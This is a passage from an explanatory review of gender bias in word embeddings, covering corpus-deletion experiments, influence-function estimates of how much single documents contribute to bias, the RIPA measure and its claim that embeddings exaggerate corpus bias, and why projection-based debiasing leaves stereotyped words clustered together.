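| Family | web pages | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Family | Wikipedia | 78.1% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Male–female | web pages | 48.0% | 42.8% | 38.6% |
| Male–female | Wikipedia | 51.8% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

Deleting sentences also leaves less text about each word, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. With these replacements, accuracy on the family questions for the web pages was 82.0 percent in the milder version and 72.9 percent in the harsher one. Most of the loss therefore came from the missing co-occurrences, not the shortage of text. Chiang and colleagues call the overall degradation marginal, which describes the milder version better than it describes a fall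 of 18 to 21 points.

Still, most of the relation survived. In the milder version, the corpus keeps a sentence about a king and his throne and another about a queen and her throne. The embedding can learn from the first that kings are royal and male, and from the second that queens are royal and female, without the two words ever appearing together. In the harsher version, words outside the list, such as "beard" and "pregnant", could still separate the male words from the female ones.

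Isolated facts depended more on being stated directly. When the group deleted sentences that named a country together with its capital, accuracy on one large set of capitals fell from 49.4 to 31.3 percent. For Spain, the embedding's top two answers became Barcelona and Valencia, with Madrid in fifth place. The embedding still captured the broad pattern that the answer was a large Spanish city, but no longer identified the right one. Gender is also a broad pattern, which training tends to keep.

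These questions test words that are gendered by definition. Deleting the sentences in which "nurse" appears near "she" and then measuring whether "nurse" still leans female would show more directly how much of an occupational stereotype can survive without any explicit link. Chiang and colleagues did not run that experiment.

### One cell in each row

Korchinski and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the deletion test by editing the finished PMI table for Wikipedia instead of removing sentences. They set the cells for the analogy pairs to zero, as if "king" and "queen" co-occurred as often as chance predicts, and left all other cells the same. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they did this for every family of analogies at once. It fell mainly in embeddings with many dimensions, where the altered cells added weak, noisy patterns.

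In a model where each word is a combination of twelve yes-or-no attributes, there are 4,096 possible words. A table with a row and a column for each word has nearly 17 million cells. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting the entries for all these pairs changes only one of the 4,096 cells in each row.

The effect on the embedding depends on the size of this change relative to the strength of the patterns in the table. If each deleted cell holds a value of about 1, the change has a size of at most √4,096, or 64. The strength of the gender pattern grows with the number of words, so it is on the order of 4,096. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the strength of the pattern but increases the size of the change by only about 40 percent. In a large vocabulary, the change becomes negligible and the vectors barely move.

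Karkada and colleagues found the same robustness with the months of the year. They removed all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table with 25,000 words and built a 1,000-dimensional embedding from what remained. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted values.

Seasonal words such as "ski" made this possible, because their counts still reflect where each month falls in the year. In a much smaller table, a few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not help.

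If this carries over to stereotypes, removing the sentences that state a stereotype will have little effect, because the pattern is also present in thousands of cells that involve neither the occupation nor a pronoun. But an occupation is only one word, and its lean toward one gender may depend more on a few cells than the overall gender pattern does. Finding out how much particular texts matter requires removing them and measuring the result.

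### What does one article contribute?

Brunet's group set out to measure this for every document in a corpus. They defined the differential bias of a document as

Δ = B(embedding trained on the whole corpus) − B(embedding trained without the document)

where B is any measure of bias. A positive value means that the document increases the measured bias. For B they used the WEAT effect size, in one test of whether science words are closer to male words than arts words are, and in another of whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons.

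One of their corpora had 1,412,846 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with nearly a billion words. The other had 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, with 17 million words. Calculating Δ by brute force would mean training a new GloVe embedding for each article, or more than 1.4 million embeddings for the newspaper alone.

They avoided this with influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a fitted model would change if some of its data were missing. For example, if you remove one score from a set of a thousand test scores, you can work out the new average from the old average and the removed score, without adding up the other 999.

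The calculation is harder for GloVe because changing one vector affects the best position of all the others. An exact treatment of the *Times* embedding would need a table with about 86 million rows and as many columns. To avoid this, Brunet and colleagues trained the embedding once in the normal way, then assumed that the context vectors and the correction for each word stay fixed. The best vector for a word then depends only on that word's own row of counts, so each word needs only a 200-by-200 table.

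The new vector is approximately

new w ≈ old w − (1/V) × H⁻¹ × [slope without the document − slope with it]

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and the slope measures how quickly the fit to a word's counts would change if the word's vector moved. Training stops near the point where the slope is zero. Subtracting an article's counts changes the slope there slightly, so the best position moves a short distance. H is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the vector moves. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance to the new best position.

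WEAT uses only a few words, 32 in the science and arts test. For each article, the program updates the vectors of the test words it contains, recalculates the effect size and records the difference.

### Lost between training runs

The vast majority of articles had an estimated effect close to zero. Brunet's group could not check such small estimates one at a time, because GloVe starts from random numbers and produces slightly different vectors on each run. Over ten runs on the same *Times* articles, the science and arts score averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.124, about 11 percent of the mean.

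The most influential article in the corpus changed the score by an estimated 0.5 percent. Detecting a change that small against variation of 11 percent would require training roughly 3,500 embeddings with the article and as many without it. For a typical article, the number would be far larger.

The researchers therefore removed articles in groups. Some groups contained the articles with the largest predicted effects (10 to 1,000 articles in the Wikipedia corpus and 100 to 10,000 in the *Times*), and others were chosen at random. After each removal, they trained five new embeddings and compared the actual scores with the predictions.

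The predictions were very accurate for the targeted groups, with an r² between 0.986 and 0.997 in the four combinations of corpus and test. They underestimated the change when a removal reversed the direction of the bias, but still ranked the groups correctly. This is strong evidence for the method, but only indirect evidence for any single article.

Removing a targeted group changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, while removing a random group did so in only 2 of 36. Both of those cases were in the smaller Wikipedia corpus, in the test with instruments and weapons. In the *Times*, even removing 10,000 articles at random had no detectable effect.

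### Obituaries of astronomers

Brunet's group listed the 50 *Times* articles with the most influence on the science and arts score. The ones that strengthened the link between science and men were mostly ordinary reports about male scientists and engineers. The obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory, ranked first among them, and several other astronomers' obituaries ranked just below it. Another was "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list of almost exclusively male names.

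Among the articles that weakened the link, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" had the second-largest effect. It describes discrimination against female astronomers, including gaps in pay and recognition, but it reduces the measured bias because it puts "women" and "she" near "astronomy", whereas the obituary increases the bias by putting "he" there. The measured bias depends less on what an article says about women in science than on which words appear near each other, so a filter that removed sexist statements would leave the obituary in.

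An article's effect did not always match its content. A guide to events on Long Island announced an astronomy evening by a women's science group, yet it strengthened the link between science and men. Two or three of the 50 articles seemed to have nothing to do with the subject.

Some of the influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms along with male or female words. This is second-order association at the level of documents, and it helps explain why direct counts are a poor way to find such articles. Brunet and colleagues tried the obvious shortcut of running WEAT on the corpus's positive PMI table and looking for the articles that changed that score most. Over 2,000 random sets of words, the PMI scores and the GloVe scores were clearly related, with an r² of 0.725. But the articles that the two methods picked out had very different effects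 on GloVe when the group removed them from the Wikipedia corpus:

| Articles removed to lower the score | Chosen with PMI | Chosen with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A change beyond −100 percent means that the link reversed direction.

The influential articles also affected word2vec. The group trained it on the *Times* without the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, less than 1 percent of the corpus, and its score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on analogy questions did not change noticeably, so the removal had not simply damaged the embedding.

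### When a few documents are enough

Removing 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07 percent of the corpus, reversed the science and arts score in GloVe. The way WEAT works explains much of how so few articles could have this effect, even if the bias is spread thinly over all 1.4 million. Each list in the test has eight words, and each word counts equally however rare it is. A rare word has few co-occurrences, so removing a small number of articles can move its vector a long way. The rarer a word was, the more its position shifted when the researchers removed articles (r² = 0.828 between the shift and the logarithm of the word's frequency).

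"Hers" and "astronomy" were the rarest words in their respective lists. A large share of the 50 most influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy. Several others were about hormone therapy, including the one that most weakened the measured link between women and science. A well-known hormone therapy trial at the time had the acronym HERS, which a program that ignores capitals cannot distinguish from the pronoun. This is probably why some of these articles were among the 50. If so, part of the measured link came from the name of a medical study.

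The reversal therefore shows how easily someone could manipulate this particular score. It is weaker evidence that a thousand articles contain most of the association between men and science in the *Times*. Repeating the test with the rarest words left out, or given less weight, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Individual documents can have more influence in a smaller corpus. In the Simple English Wikipedia, the ten most influential articles together accounted for 40 percent of the score. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found that including particular documents could substantially change how close words were to each other, and that the effect was stronger in small corpora. They recommend never relying on a single embedding, and instead training embeddings on many random samples of the documents and averaging the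 results. This advice applies especially to embeddings of one region's tweets or one decade's books, where the effect of a few unusual texts could be mistaken for a feature of the culture.

For common words in a corpus as large as the *Times*, it is close to literally true that no single document shows the bias. The most influential article had a twentieth of the effect of starting the training from different random numbers. The claim is weaker for rare words and small corpora, where a handful of texts can produce much of the bias score. It also concerns only the bias of the corpus as a whole. A single article can be sexist, and a careful reader will notice, but won't learn from it how the other million articles are biased overall.

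## Does the embedding exaggerate the corpus or only reflect it?

Most words lean about as far towards "he" or "she" in an embedding as they do in the text it was trained on, but stereotyped words do not. In the main study of the question, "nurse" and "housekeeper" leaned much further towards women in the vectors than in the corpus. The study covers only one corpus and one training method, and the size of the gap depends on two constants that the researchers had to assume. Their explanation is plausible, though, and a few invented words are enough to show how it works.

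### A score for both text and vectors

Comparing a corpus with an embedding takes a score that one can calculate from either. WEAT doesn't help, because its effect size ignores how strong the associations are. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed the relational inner product association (RIPA) to allow the comparison. It is the dot product of a word's vector w with a gender direction b of length 1:

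RIPA(w) = w · b

For a single pair such as "he" (x) and "she" (y), b is the difference between their vectors divided by its length, (x − y) / |x − y|. For several pairs, b is the first principal component of their differences, as in Bolukbasi et al. (2016). A positive score indicates a male lean and a negative score a female lean.

If training reproduces the PMI table exactly, the dot product of w with the context vector of "he" is PMI(w, he) − log k, and the same holds for "she". Subtracting the "she" value from the "he" value cancels log k and leaves log [p(w | he) / p(w | she)], which we can calculate from word counts in the corpus.

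RIPA, however, uses the word vectors of "he" and "she", not their context vectors. Ethayarajh's group assumes that every context vector is the corresponding word vector multiplied by one constant, λ. Under that assumption,

w · (x − y) = (1/λ) × log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

It remains to divide by the length of the arrow. The group had shown in earlier work that, under the same conditions, the squared length is (α − csPMI(x, y)) / λ. Here csPMI(x, y) is PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and α is a negative constant that depends on the model. Putting the pieces together gives

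RIPA(w) = [1 / √(λ × (α − csPMI(x, y)))] × log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

The factor in front doesn't involve w, so for a given pair, RIPA is a fixed multiple of a ratio of counts. Researchers can calculate the right-hand side from the corpus and the dot product from the trained vectors. If the assumptions hold, any difference between the two is reconstruction error, the mismatch between the corpus statistics and those implied by the compressed vectors.

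In the invented corpus from the earlier explanation of PMI, the share of "nurse" among the neighbours of "she" was nine times its share among the neighbours of "he", so the logarithm is −2.20. Suppose that "he" and "she" co-occur 300 times in the corpus's 10 million pairs, ten times as many as expected by chance. Their PMI is then 2.30, the logarithm of their share of all pairs is −10.41, and their csPMI is the sum, −8.11. With λ = 1 and α = −1, the factor multiplying the first logarithm is 1/√7.11, or 0.375, so the RIPA expected from the corpus is −0.82. An embedding in which "nurse" had a RIPA of −1.2 would exaggerate the association, and one in which it had −0.5 would understate it.

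### "Nurse", "doctor" and "architect"

Ethayarajh's group trained SGNS on Wikipedia and calculated both scores for 432 words, averaging over the ten gender pairs from 2016. They took 68 stereotyped words and 164 words that are gendered by definition from the analogies that Bolukbasi's group had published. They drew another 200 words at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times, on the assumption that such words are mostly neutral. These are the average sizes of the lean, regardless of direction:

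| Words | Corpus | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped (68) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Gendered by definition (164) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Neutral (200) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The first two increases are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The change for neutral words is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.84).

Individual words moved in several ways:

| Word | Corpus | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
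| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | +0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | +0.058 | +0.200 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 |
| ballpark | +0.254 | +0.050 |

"Doctor" leans female in the text by a ratio that corrects for how common the gendered words are. "He" is more than three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia, so "doctor" can appear near "he" more often in total and still make up a larger share of the words near "she".

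"Architect" leaned slightly female in the corpus and male in the embedding. Because the averages ignore direction, this counts as an increase of 0.099. For such a word, the embedding moves towards the stereotype by contradicting the corpus rather than exaggerating it. The paper doesn't report how many of the 68 words reversed direction.

Some of the random words lean strongly towards one gender. Among these, "hormonal" became more gendered in the embedding and "ballpark" became less so. The group's earlier experiments had found that the reconstruction errors for pairs of words average zero and are larger for pairs that rarely co-occur. Such errors would push random words in either direction and leave their average nearly unchanged, as happened here. They wouldn't by themselves explain why the stereotyped words became more gendered.

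### How much depends on the two constants?

Only the corpus score contains λ and α. The embedding score comes directly from the vectors, so a wrong guess about either constant changes only the corpus side of the comparison.

The constant λ is the length of the context vectors relative to the word vectors. Halving every word vector and doubling every context vector would leave their dot products unchanged, so SGNS would make the same predictions. But every RIPA score would fall by half, and λ would rise from 1 to 4. The researchers set λ to 1 because earlier work led them to expect a value near that in practice.

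They set α to −1 because the formula for the arrow's length then fit the ten gender pairs best, and they describe this value as an estimate. The choice of α matters less, since changing it from −1 to −3 in the example above would move the corpus score for "nurse" from −0.82 to −0.97.

The average score for stereotyped words is 1.78 times as high in the embedding as in the corpus. Because the corpus score is proportional to 1/√λ, lowering λ from 1 to about 0.32 would make the two averages equal. That change would also raise the corpus score for neutral words from 0.125 to 0.222, so the embedding would appear to preserve the lean of stereotyped words and nearly halve that of neutral ones.

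On either reading, stereotyped words become more gendered relative to neutral words by a factor of about 1.9, since λ multiplies every corpus score by the same amount. This relative result is much safer than the claim that "nurse" became five and a half times as gendered. It is also the result that matters for many uses, because a program that ranks or sorts words depends on their relative positions.

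The choice of words is a more serious problem for the relative result. Bolukbasi's group generated the stereotyped analogies from an embedding and then had crowd workers rate them, so a word could get onto the list only if it contributed to a strongly gendered pair in an embedding. The random words were not selected this way. If error in the vectors helped put a word on the list, the raw counts should show a weaker gender lean than the vectors do. The 2016 vectors came from Google News and the later ones from Wikipedia, so the two sets don't share all their errors, but they do share a training method. A list of occupations taken from job statistics instead of an embedding would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

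One could also drop both constants. The dot product of "nurse" with the context vector of "he", minus its dot product with the context vector of "she", should equal the logarithm of the corpus ratio. Ethayarajh's group didn't report this version. It would also separate two possible causes of a gap between RIPA and the corpus score, which are imperfect compression and a failure of the assumed link between word vectors and context vectors. SGNS fits the dot product between a word vector and a context vector, but RIPA multiplies one word vector by another, so it relies on that link even if the compression is perfect.

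### Squeezing two scores into one

Compression can produce all the changes in the second table, including the reversal. To illustrate this, five words each have two invented scores. The gender score runs from −1 (appears with female words) to +1 (appears with male words). The context score runs from −1 (appears with words about care, such as "ward" and "infant") to +1 (appears with words about building and machines).

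"Midwife" and "governess" are at (−1, −1), and "engineer" and "mechanic" are at (1, 1). "Nurse" is at (−0.2, −1) because it appears almost entirely in care contexts but leans only a little towards female words.

An embedding with two dimensions could store these scores exactly. An embedding with one dimension has to place every word on a single line, and the best line is the one that keeps the total squared distance from the words as small as possible. Here it runs through the origin in the direction (0.67, 0.75). To find where a word lands, one takes the dot product of its scores with this direction and multiplies the direction by the result. The gender score after compression is therefore

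0.67 × (0.67 × gender + 0.75 × context) ≈ 0.44 × gender + 0.50 × context

More than half of the weight is now on context. The results are:

| Word | Gender before | Context before | Gender after |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife, governess | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.94 |
| engineer, mechanic | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.94 |
| nurse | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.59 |
| architect | −0.10 | +0.80 | +0.35 |
| doctor | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

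("Architect" and "doctor" played no part in choosing the line. They show what it does to other words.)

"Nurse" becomes almost three times as female, because care words and female words occur together in the rest of this small vocabulary. The gender lean of "architect" reverses because the word appears in contexts similar to those of "engineer". "Doctor" loses nearly all of its lean. The four words that fit the pattern perfectly become slightly less gendered.

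So compression can weaken an association as well as strengthen it. It replaces part of what the corpus records about a word with what the word's contexts would predict. The word's lean grows if its contexts suggest a stronger lean than its own counts do, and shrinks if they suggest a weaker one. For example, a word at (−1, 0) always appears with female words but in neutral surroundings, so its lean would shrink from −1 to −0.44.

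An actual embedding has hundreds of dimensions and can keep many patterns apart, so it doesn't have to place "nurse" on a single line between care and machinery. But its dimensions are still limited, and training uses them for patterns that many words share. If one occupation is less associated with women than the words around it suggest, training is less likely to capture that exception because it applies to only one word.

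### Which words pull "nurse" towards "she"?

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to second-order association, in which words are linked through shared neighbours. "Nurse" and "she" have many neighbours in common, and when an embedding can't reproduce the co-occurrence counts exactly, those neighbours can bring the two words closer than their own count would. The researchers offered this as an interpretation and didn't test it, for example by removing the shared neighbours.

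*Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2021) provides some supporting evidence, although it had a different purpose. It is the final version of a 2018 draft that argued for measuring bias by direct co-occurrence alone. The team wanted to know which context words account for the usual gender score, which is the difference between a word's average similarity to female words and to male words. They expanded each word's vector into a row with one entry per context word, multiplied the rows for an occupation and for the gendered words entry by entry, and looked for the largest contributions.

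For "nurse", the five largest contributions came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". For "housekeeper" they came from "matron", "midwife", "nurse", "maid" and "governess", and for "captain" from "commanded", "capt", "quartermaster", "enlisted" and "Hugh". Most of these words name other jobs or belong to the vocabulary of a hospital or an army, rather than simply meaning "woman" or "man". They work much like the context score in the example above. Shared neighbours therefore contribute heavily to the similarity between "nurse" and the female words, but the analysis doesn't show that they push it above the level in the corpus, because it has no corpus score to compare with.

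Rekabsaz and colleagues regard most of this contribution as contamination. They argue that if the question is how far people see nurses as female, the association between "nurse" and "midwife" is irrelevant, since a midwife is by definition someone who does a certain job. They concede that researchers sometimes do want to measure shared neighbours. A study of whether a corpus associates girls with pink might need to count the indirect link through clothes, even if few sentences contain both "girl" and "pink".

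### Direct association and the job market

Rekabsaz's team propose an alternative that uses only direct association. For each occupation, they take the dot products of its vector with the context vectors of 28 female and 28 male words, turn them into probabilities with the function σ from the SGNS objective, and subtract the male average from the female one. Because the vectors are compressed, this gives an estimate even for pairs that never co-occur, for which the raw count is zero.

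They tested it on Wikipedia against the percentage of women in American occupations, using a set of 40 occupations from the Department of Labor and another of 96 from the census. The correlations (Pearson's r) include a projection on the gender direction that follows the same formula as RIPA:

| Vectors and measure | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI, similarity | 0.46 | 0.52 |
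| Positive PMI, direct | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| SGNS, similarity | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| SGNS, projection (RIPA) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| SGNS, direct | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, similarity | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GloVe, direct | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Direct association does better except with GloVe on the smaller set. The draft claimed a consistent advantage for all the models, but the final version names this exception. The differences for SGNS are small. With 96 occupations, a correlation near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.06, although comparing two measures on the same occupations is somewhat more precise than that suggests. When Valentini and colleagues ran a similar comparison with plain counts, the direct measure did about as well as the embeddings for occupations and slightly better for unisex first names (0.78 against 0.75). They stress that the methods perform comparably and that they weren't trying to show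 which is best.

A measure that fits job statistics more closely may also not be a more accurate measure of the text. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) found that "librarian" leans male in Wikipedia, although most American librarians are women. They explain that the librarians in Wikipedia mostly held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, that historically went to men. An accurate measure of the corpus should therefore score "librarian" as male, even though this lowers its correlation with job statistics.

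Bommasani and Liang also doubt measures built on a first principal component. Across 104 professions, they found that the scores proposed by Bolukbasi's and Ethayarajh's groups in many cases did not track women's share of the jobs, while scores based on averaged vectors did. Yet the projection in the table above does almost as well as similarity on the census occupations (0.64 against 0.65). The two studies used different embeddings and word lists, so RIPA may be sensitive to those choices.

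Direct association also gave a stronger female lean for a few occupations, notably "nurse" and "housekeeper". This appears at first to contradict Ethayarajh's group, who attribute the exaggeration of the same two words to shared neighbours. If shared neighbours inflate the score, a measure that leaves them out should give a lower one.

Part of the explanation is that Rekabsaz's team rescaled each measure so that the weakest association in the vocabulary became 0 and the strongest became 1. "More severe" therefore means closer to the extremes of that measure, which doesn't show how strongly the corpus associates a word with a gender. The other part is that their direct measure comes from vectors that training has already compressed, not from counts, so it may include any effect compression has on "nurse". Both studies could be right if the trained vectors exaggerate the direct association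 and the similarity measure then dilutes it with words that have little to do with gender.

Another of the team's experiments indicates that the embedding needs some bias in the corpus to exaggerate. The team copied the corpus's sentences with the gendered words swapped, such as "she" for "he" and the reverse, then added half of the copies to the corpus, and later all of them. In a plot of ten initially biased occupations, five in each direction, the bias fell at each step. With all the copies added, all ten were within the range the team treats as unbiased. In the team's 2018 draft, the average change over all gender-neutral occupations was 0.044 and then 0.016 with the direct measure, against 0.037 and 0.012 with similarity. Full swapping balances shared neighbours as well as direct co-occurrence, since "midwife" and "matron" now appear as often near "he" as near "she", so the experiment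 can't be used to separate the effects of the two routes.

### Dimensions, windows and training methods

If compression causes the exaggeration, embeddings with fewer dimensions should exaggerate more. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (Rai and Awekar, 2023) comes closest to testing this. Rai and Awekar trained word2vec embeddings of seven sizes, between 20 and 1,000 dimensions, on Wikipedia and ran eight WEAT tests on each. They used the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, not skip-gram.

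They conclude that bias varies considerably with the number of dimensions but in no uniform direction. For word2vec, though, the score fell as dimensions increased in six of the eight tests, including all three about gender, with correlations of −0.84 for names and careers, −0.62 for math and arts, and −0.56 for science and arts. With only seven embeddings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so only the first of these is. Even the effect for names and careers hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.04 around an average of 1.85. In fastText, a related program that also uses parts of words, the directions were mixed, and the three gender tests went against the stereotype on average.

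These results loosely fit the compression account but don't test it. Without a bias score for the corpus, a WEAT score that falls as dimensions increase can mean that the small embeddings exaggerate the corpus's bias or that the large ones understate it. WEAT also divides by the spread of the words' association scores, which may change with the number of dimensions.

Cosine similarity causes a similar problem for the finding by Mirzaev and colleagues that the average gender lean of professions shrinks in larger embeddings. They suggest projecting a large embedding into fewer dimensions to see whether its measured bias returns. The same test would help here. If the lean of "nurse" grew faster than that of random words as the vectors lost dimensions, compression would be the obvious cause.

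In the simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues, stopping training early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Short training should therefore pull "nurse" towards its surroundings, as a small embedding does.

Their work also points to an opposite effect. The table their model compresses is less extreme than PMI, especially for strong associations. A pair that co-occurs twenty times as often as chance has a PMI of 3.00 but a score of only 1.81 in their table. If word2vec behaves like the model, it understates strong direct associations even before it drops patterns. The net result for a word depends on which effect is larger, and the average in the Wikipedia study can't separate them. Karkada and colleagues didn't measure gender bias.

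For GloVe, the corpus side of the comparison is harder to calculate because the formula for RIPA includes a correction that GloVe learns for each word, which can't be calculated directly from the corpus. If these corrections equal the logarithms of the word counts, as some researchers have conjectured, GloVe's formula matches the one for SGNS. Ethayarajh's group derived the GloVe formula but ran the experiment only with SGNS.

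There is even less evidence on window size. A wider window lets "nurse" co-occur directly with pronouns that a narrow window would miss. This raises the corpus count and also changes the vectors, so the effect on the gap between them is hard to guess. Rekabsaz's team used five words on each side and Valentini's group used ten, but neither tested how varying the window affects the gap.

Bommasani and Liang made a similar comparison for the language model GPT-2. They used a classifier to measure gender associations in the model's internal vectors, and counted co-occurrences within three-sentence spans in its training text and in 250,000 samples of its output. Relative to the training text, the vectors were more biased and the output was slightly less biased. An association can therefore be stronger inside a model than in its training text or its output.

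## Why does bias survive when the gender direction is removed?

Removing the gender direction makes "nurse" equally similar to "he" and "she", but it hardly changes how similar "nurse" is to "receptionist" or "caregiver". Words that share a gender stereotype stay close together, so a program can still identify which ones were closer to "she" before the removal. Methods that remove more of this information also remove some of the words' meaning.

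### Neutralise, then equalise

The best-known repair comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* and uses the paper's gender direction g, which has length 1. The first step, neutralising, applies to every word that should have no gender. It subtracts the word's component along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" that should differ only in gender. Let ν be the midpoint of the two vectors, minus its own component along g. The new vectors are

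ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Here is an invented example with three dimensions. The first is the gender direction, with positive numbers for male.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| grandmother | (−0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (−0.71, 0.42, 0.56) |
| grandfather | (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) | (0.71, 0.42, 0.56) |

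Neutralising alone would leave "nurse" with a similarity of 0.48 to "grandmother" and 0.36 to "grandfather". Equalising makes both 0.42, but it also erases real differences between "grandmother" and "grandfather", such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb (to grandfather a regulation). For this reason, Bolukbasi's group also offered a softer version, which removed less bias.

The full repair worked well on the group's own tests. Most of the crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 she–he pairs from the Google News vectors to be stereotyped before the repair, and 6 percent after it. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed.

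But the first of these tests is lenient. The program that generates the pairs scores each pair by how nearly parallel the arrow between its words is to the arrow between "he" and "she". Once "he" and "she" are equalised, the arrow between them lies along g. The arrow between any two neutralised words is perpendicular to g, so the pair scores exactly zero, however stereotyped it is.

The group had only examples of how removing the gender direction affected associations between words that are both supposed to be neutral. After the removal, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations closest to "softball", but "bookkeeper" remained.

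### The neighbours hardly move

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether one could still tell from the repaired vectors which words had leaned male or female before the repair. They used the repaired Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users could drop that number. They left out words that are gendered by definition.

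In one test, researchers took the 500 words that had leaned most male before the gender direction was removed and the 500 that had leaned most female, then used a program to sort the 1,000 vectors into two clusters based only on closeness. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict whether each of the other 4,000 had leaned male or female. Guessing would be right half the time.

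| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, standard | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts former gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Much of the bias survives because the gender direction contributes little to the similarity between words. In the table of invented vectors, "nurse" and "receptionist" both lean strongly female, yet removing the gender direction only lowers their similarity from 0.87 to 0.80. Real leans are much smaller. The 327 occupations that Bolukbasi's group measured had an average lean of 0.08. For two words with that lean, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity, so removing it can't change a word's neighbours much.

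Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its neighbours that originally leaned male. For professions in the Google News vectors, this share correlated with the word's original lean at 0.747 before the repair and 0.606 after it. The correlation was 0.820 in GloVe and 0.792 in GN-GloVe. In WEAT, the repaired Google News vectors still linked male names with careers, maths and science, although the result for science was only just significant (p = 0.047).

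The clustering result needs careful interpretation because the experiment uses the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary. The female list starts with "petite", "mums" and "bra", and the male list includes "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". A program will get most of these right if it separates sport from clothes and motherhood, which a useful embedding should do anyway. So the experiment shows that a word's original gender association can be recovered, but not how much of the grouping is objectionable. The result for professions is more relevant to the biases people worry about.

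### A theorem about the chosen pairs

In the same year, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. The proof rests on the same assumptions as their formula for RIPA: training reproduces the table of word statistics exactly, and every context vector is the matching word vector times a constant λ. Let w be the vector for "nurse", and x and y the word vectors for "he" and "she". The gap between the table's entries for "nurse" with "he" and with "she" is then

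λ × w · (x − y)

Projection makes a word vector w perpendicular to x − y, the difference between the vectors of a gendered pair, so w has the same dot product with x and y. With several pairs, projection must remove every direction in the span of their difference vectors. The table implied by the repaired vectors then has equal entries for the two words of each chosen pair, as if the repaired words had been equally associated with both in the corpus.

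The guarantee covers only the word pairs used to define the gender direction. Ten pairs account for twenty columns in a co-occurrence table with tens of thousands, and the columns for "ward", "infant" and "patient" can still distinguish "nurse" from "engineer". A corpus can be unbiased in this sense and still use "nurse" and "midwife" in similar contexts, and an embedding trained on it would place the two words close together. The clusters are therefore to be expected even when the theorem holds. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, noting that removing the direction from "man" to "woman" doesn't make a word neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the direction between those two may be different.

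The usual repair doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It first rescales the vectors to length 1, which loses information about the table, and then removes only one principal component instead of everything the ten arrows span. Perfect reconstruction also isn't achievable with 300 dimensions.

### Which words should keep their gender?

Neutralising every word would remove the gender from "queen", so someone has to decide which words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi's group started from 218 gendered words and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the Google News embedding.

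The classifier was right more than 99 percent of the time, but only 218 of the 26,377 words in the test vocabulary were on the original list, so labelling every word neutral would also have been right 99 percent of the time. The classifier's F-score, which penalises both missed words and false alarms, was 0.63 out of a maximum of 1. The length of the list also depends heavily on the corpus. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure and got 2,141 gendered words from newswire text and 7,146 from Wikipedia.

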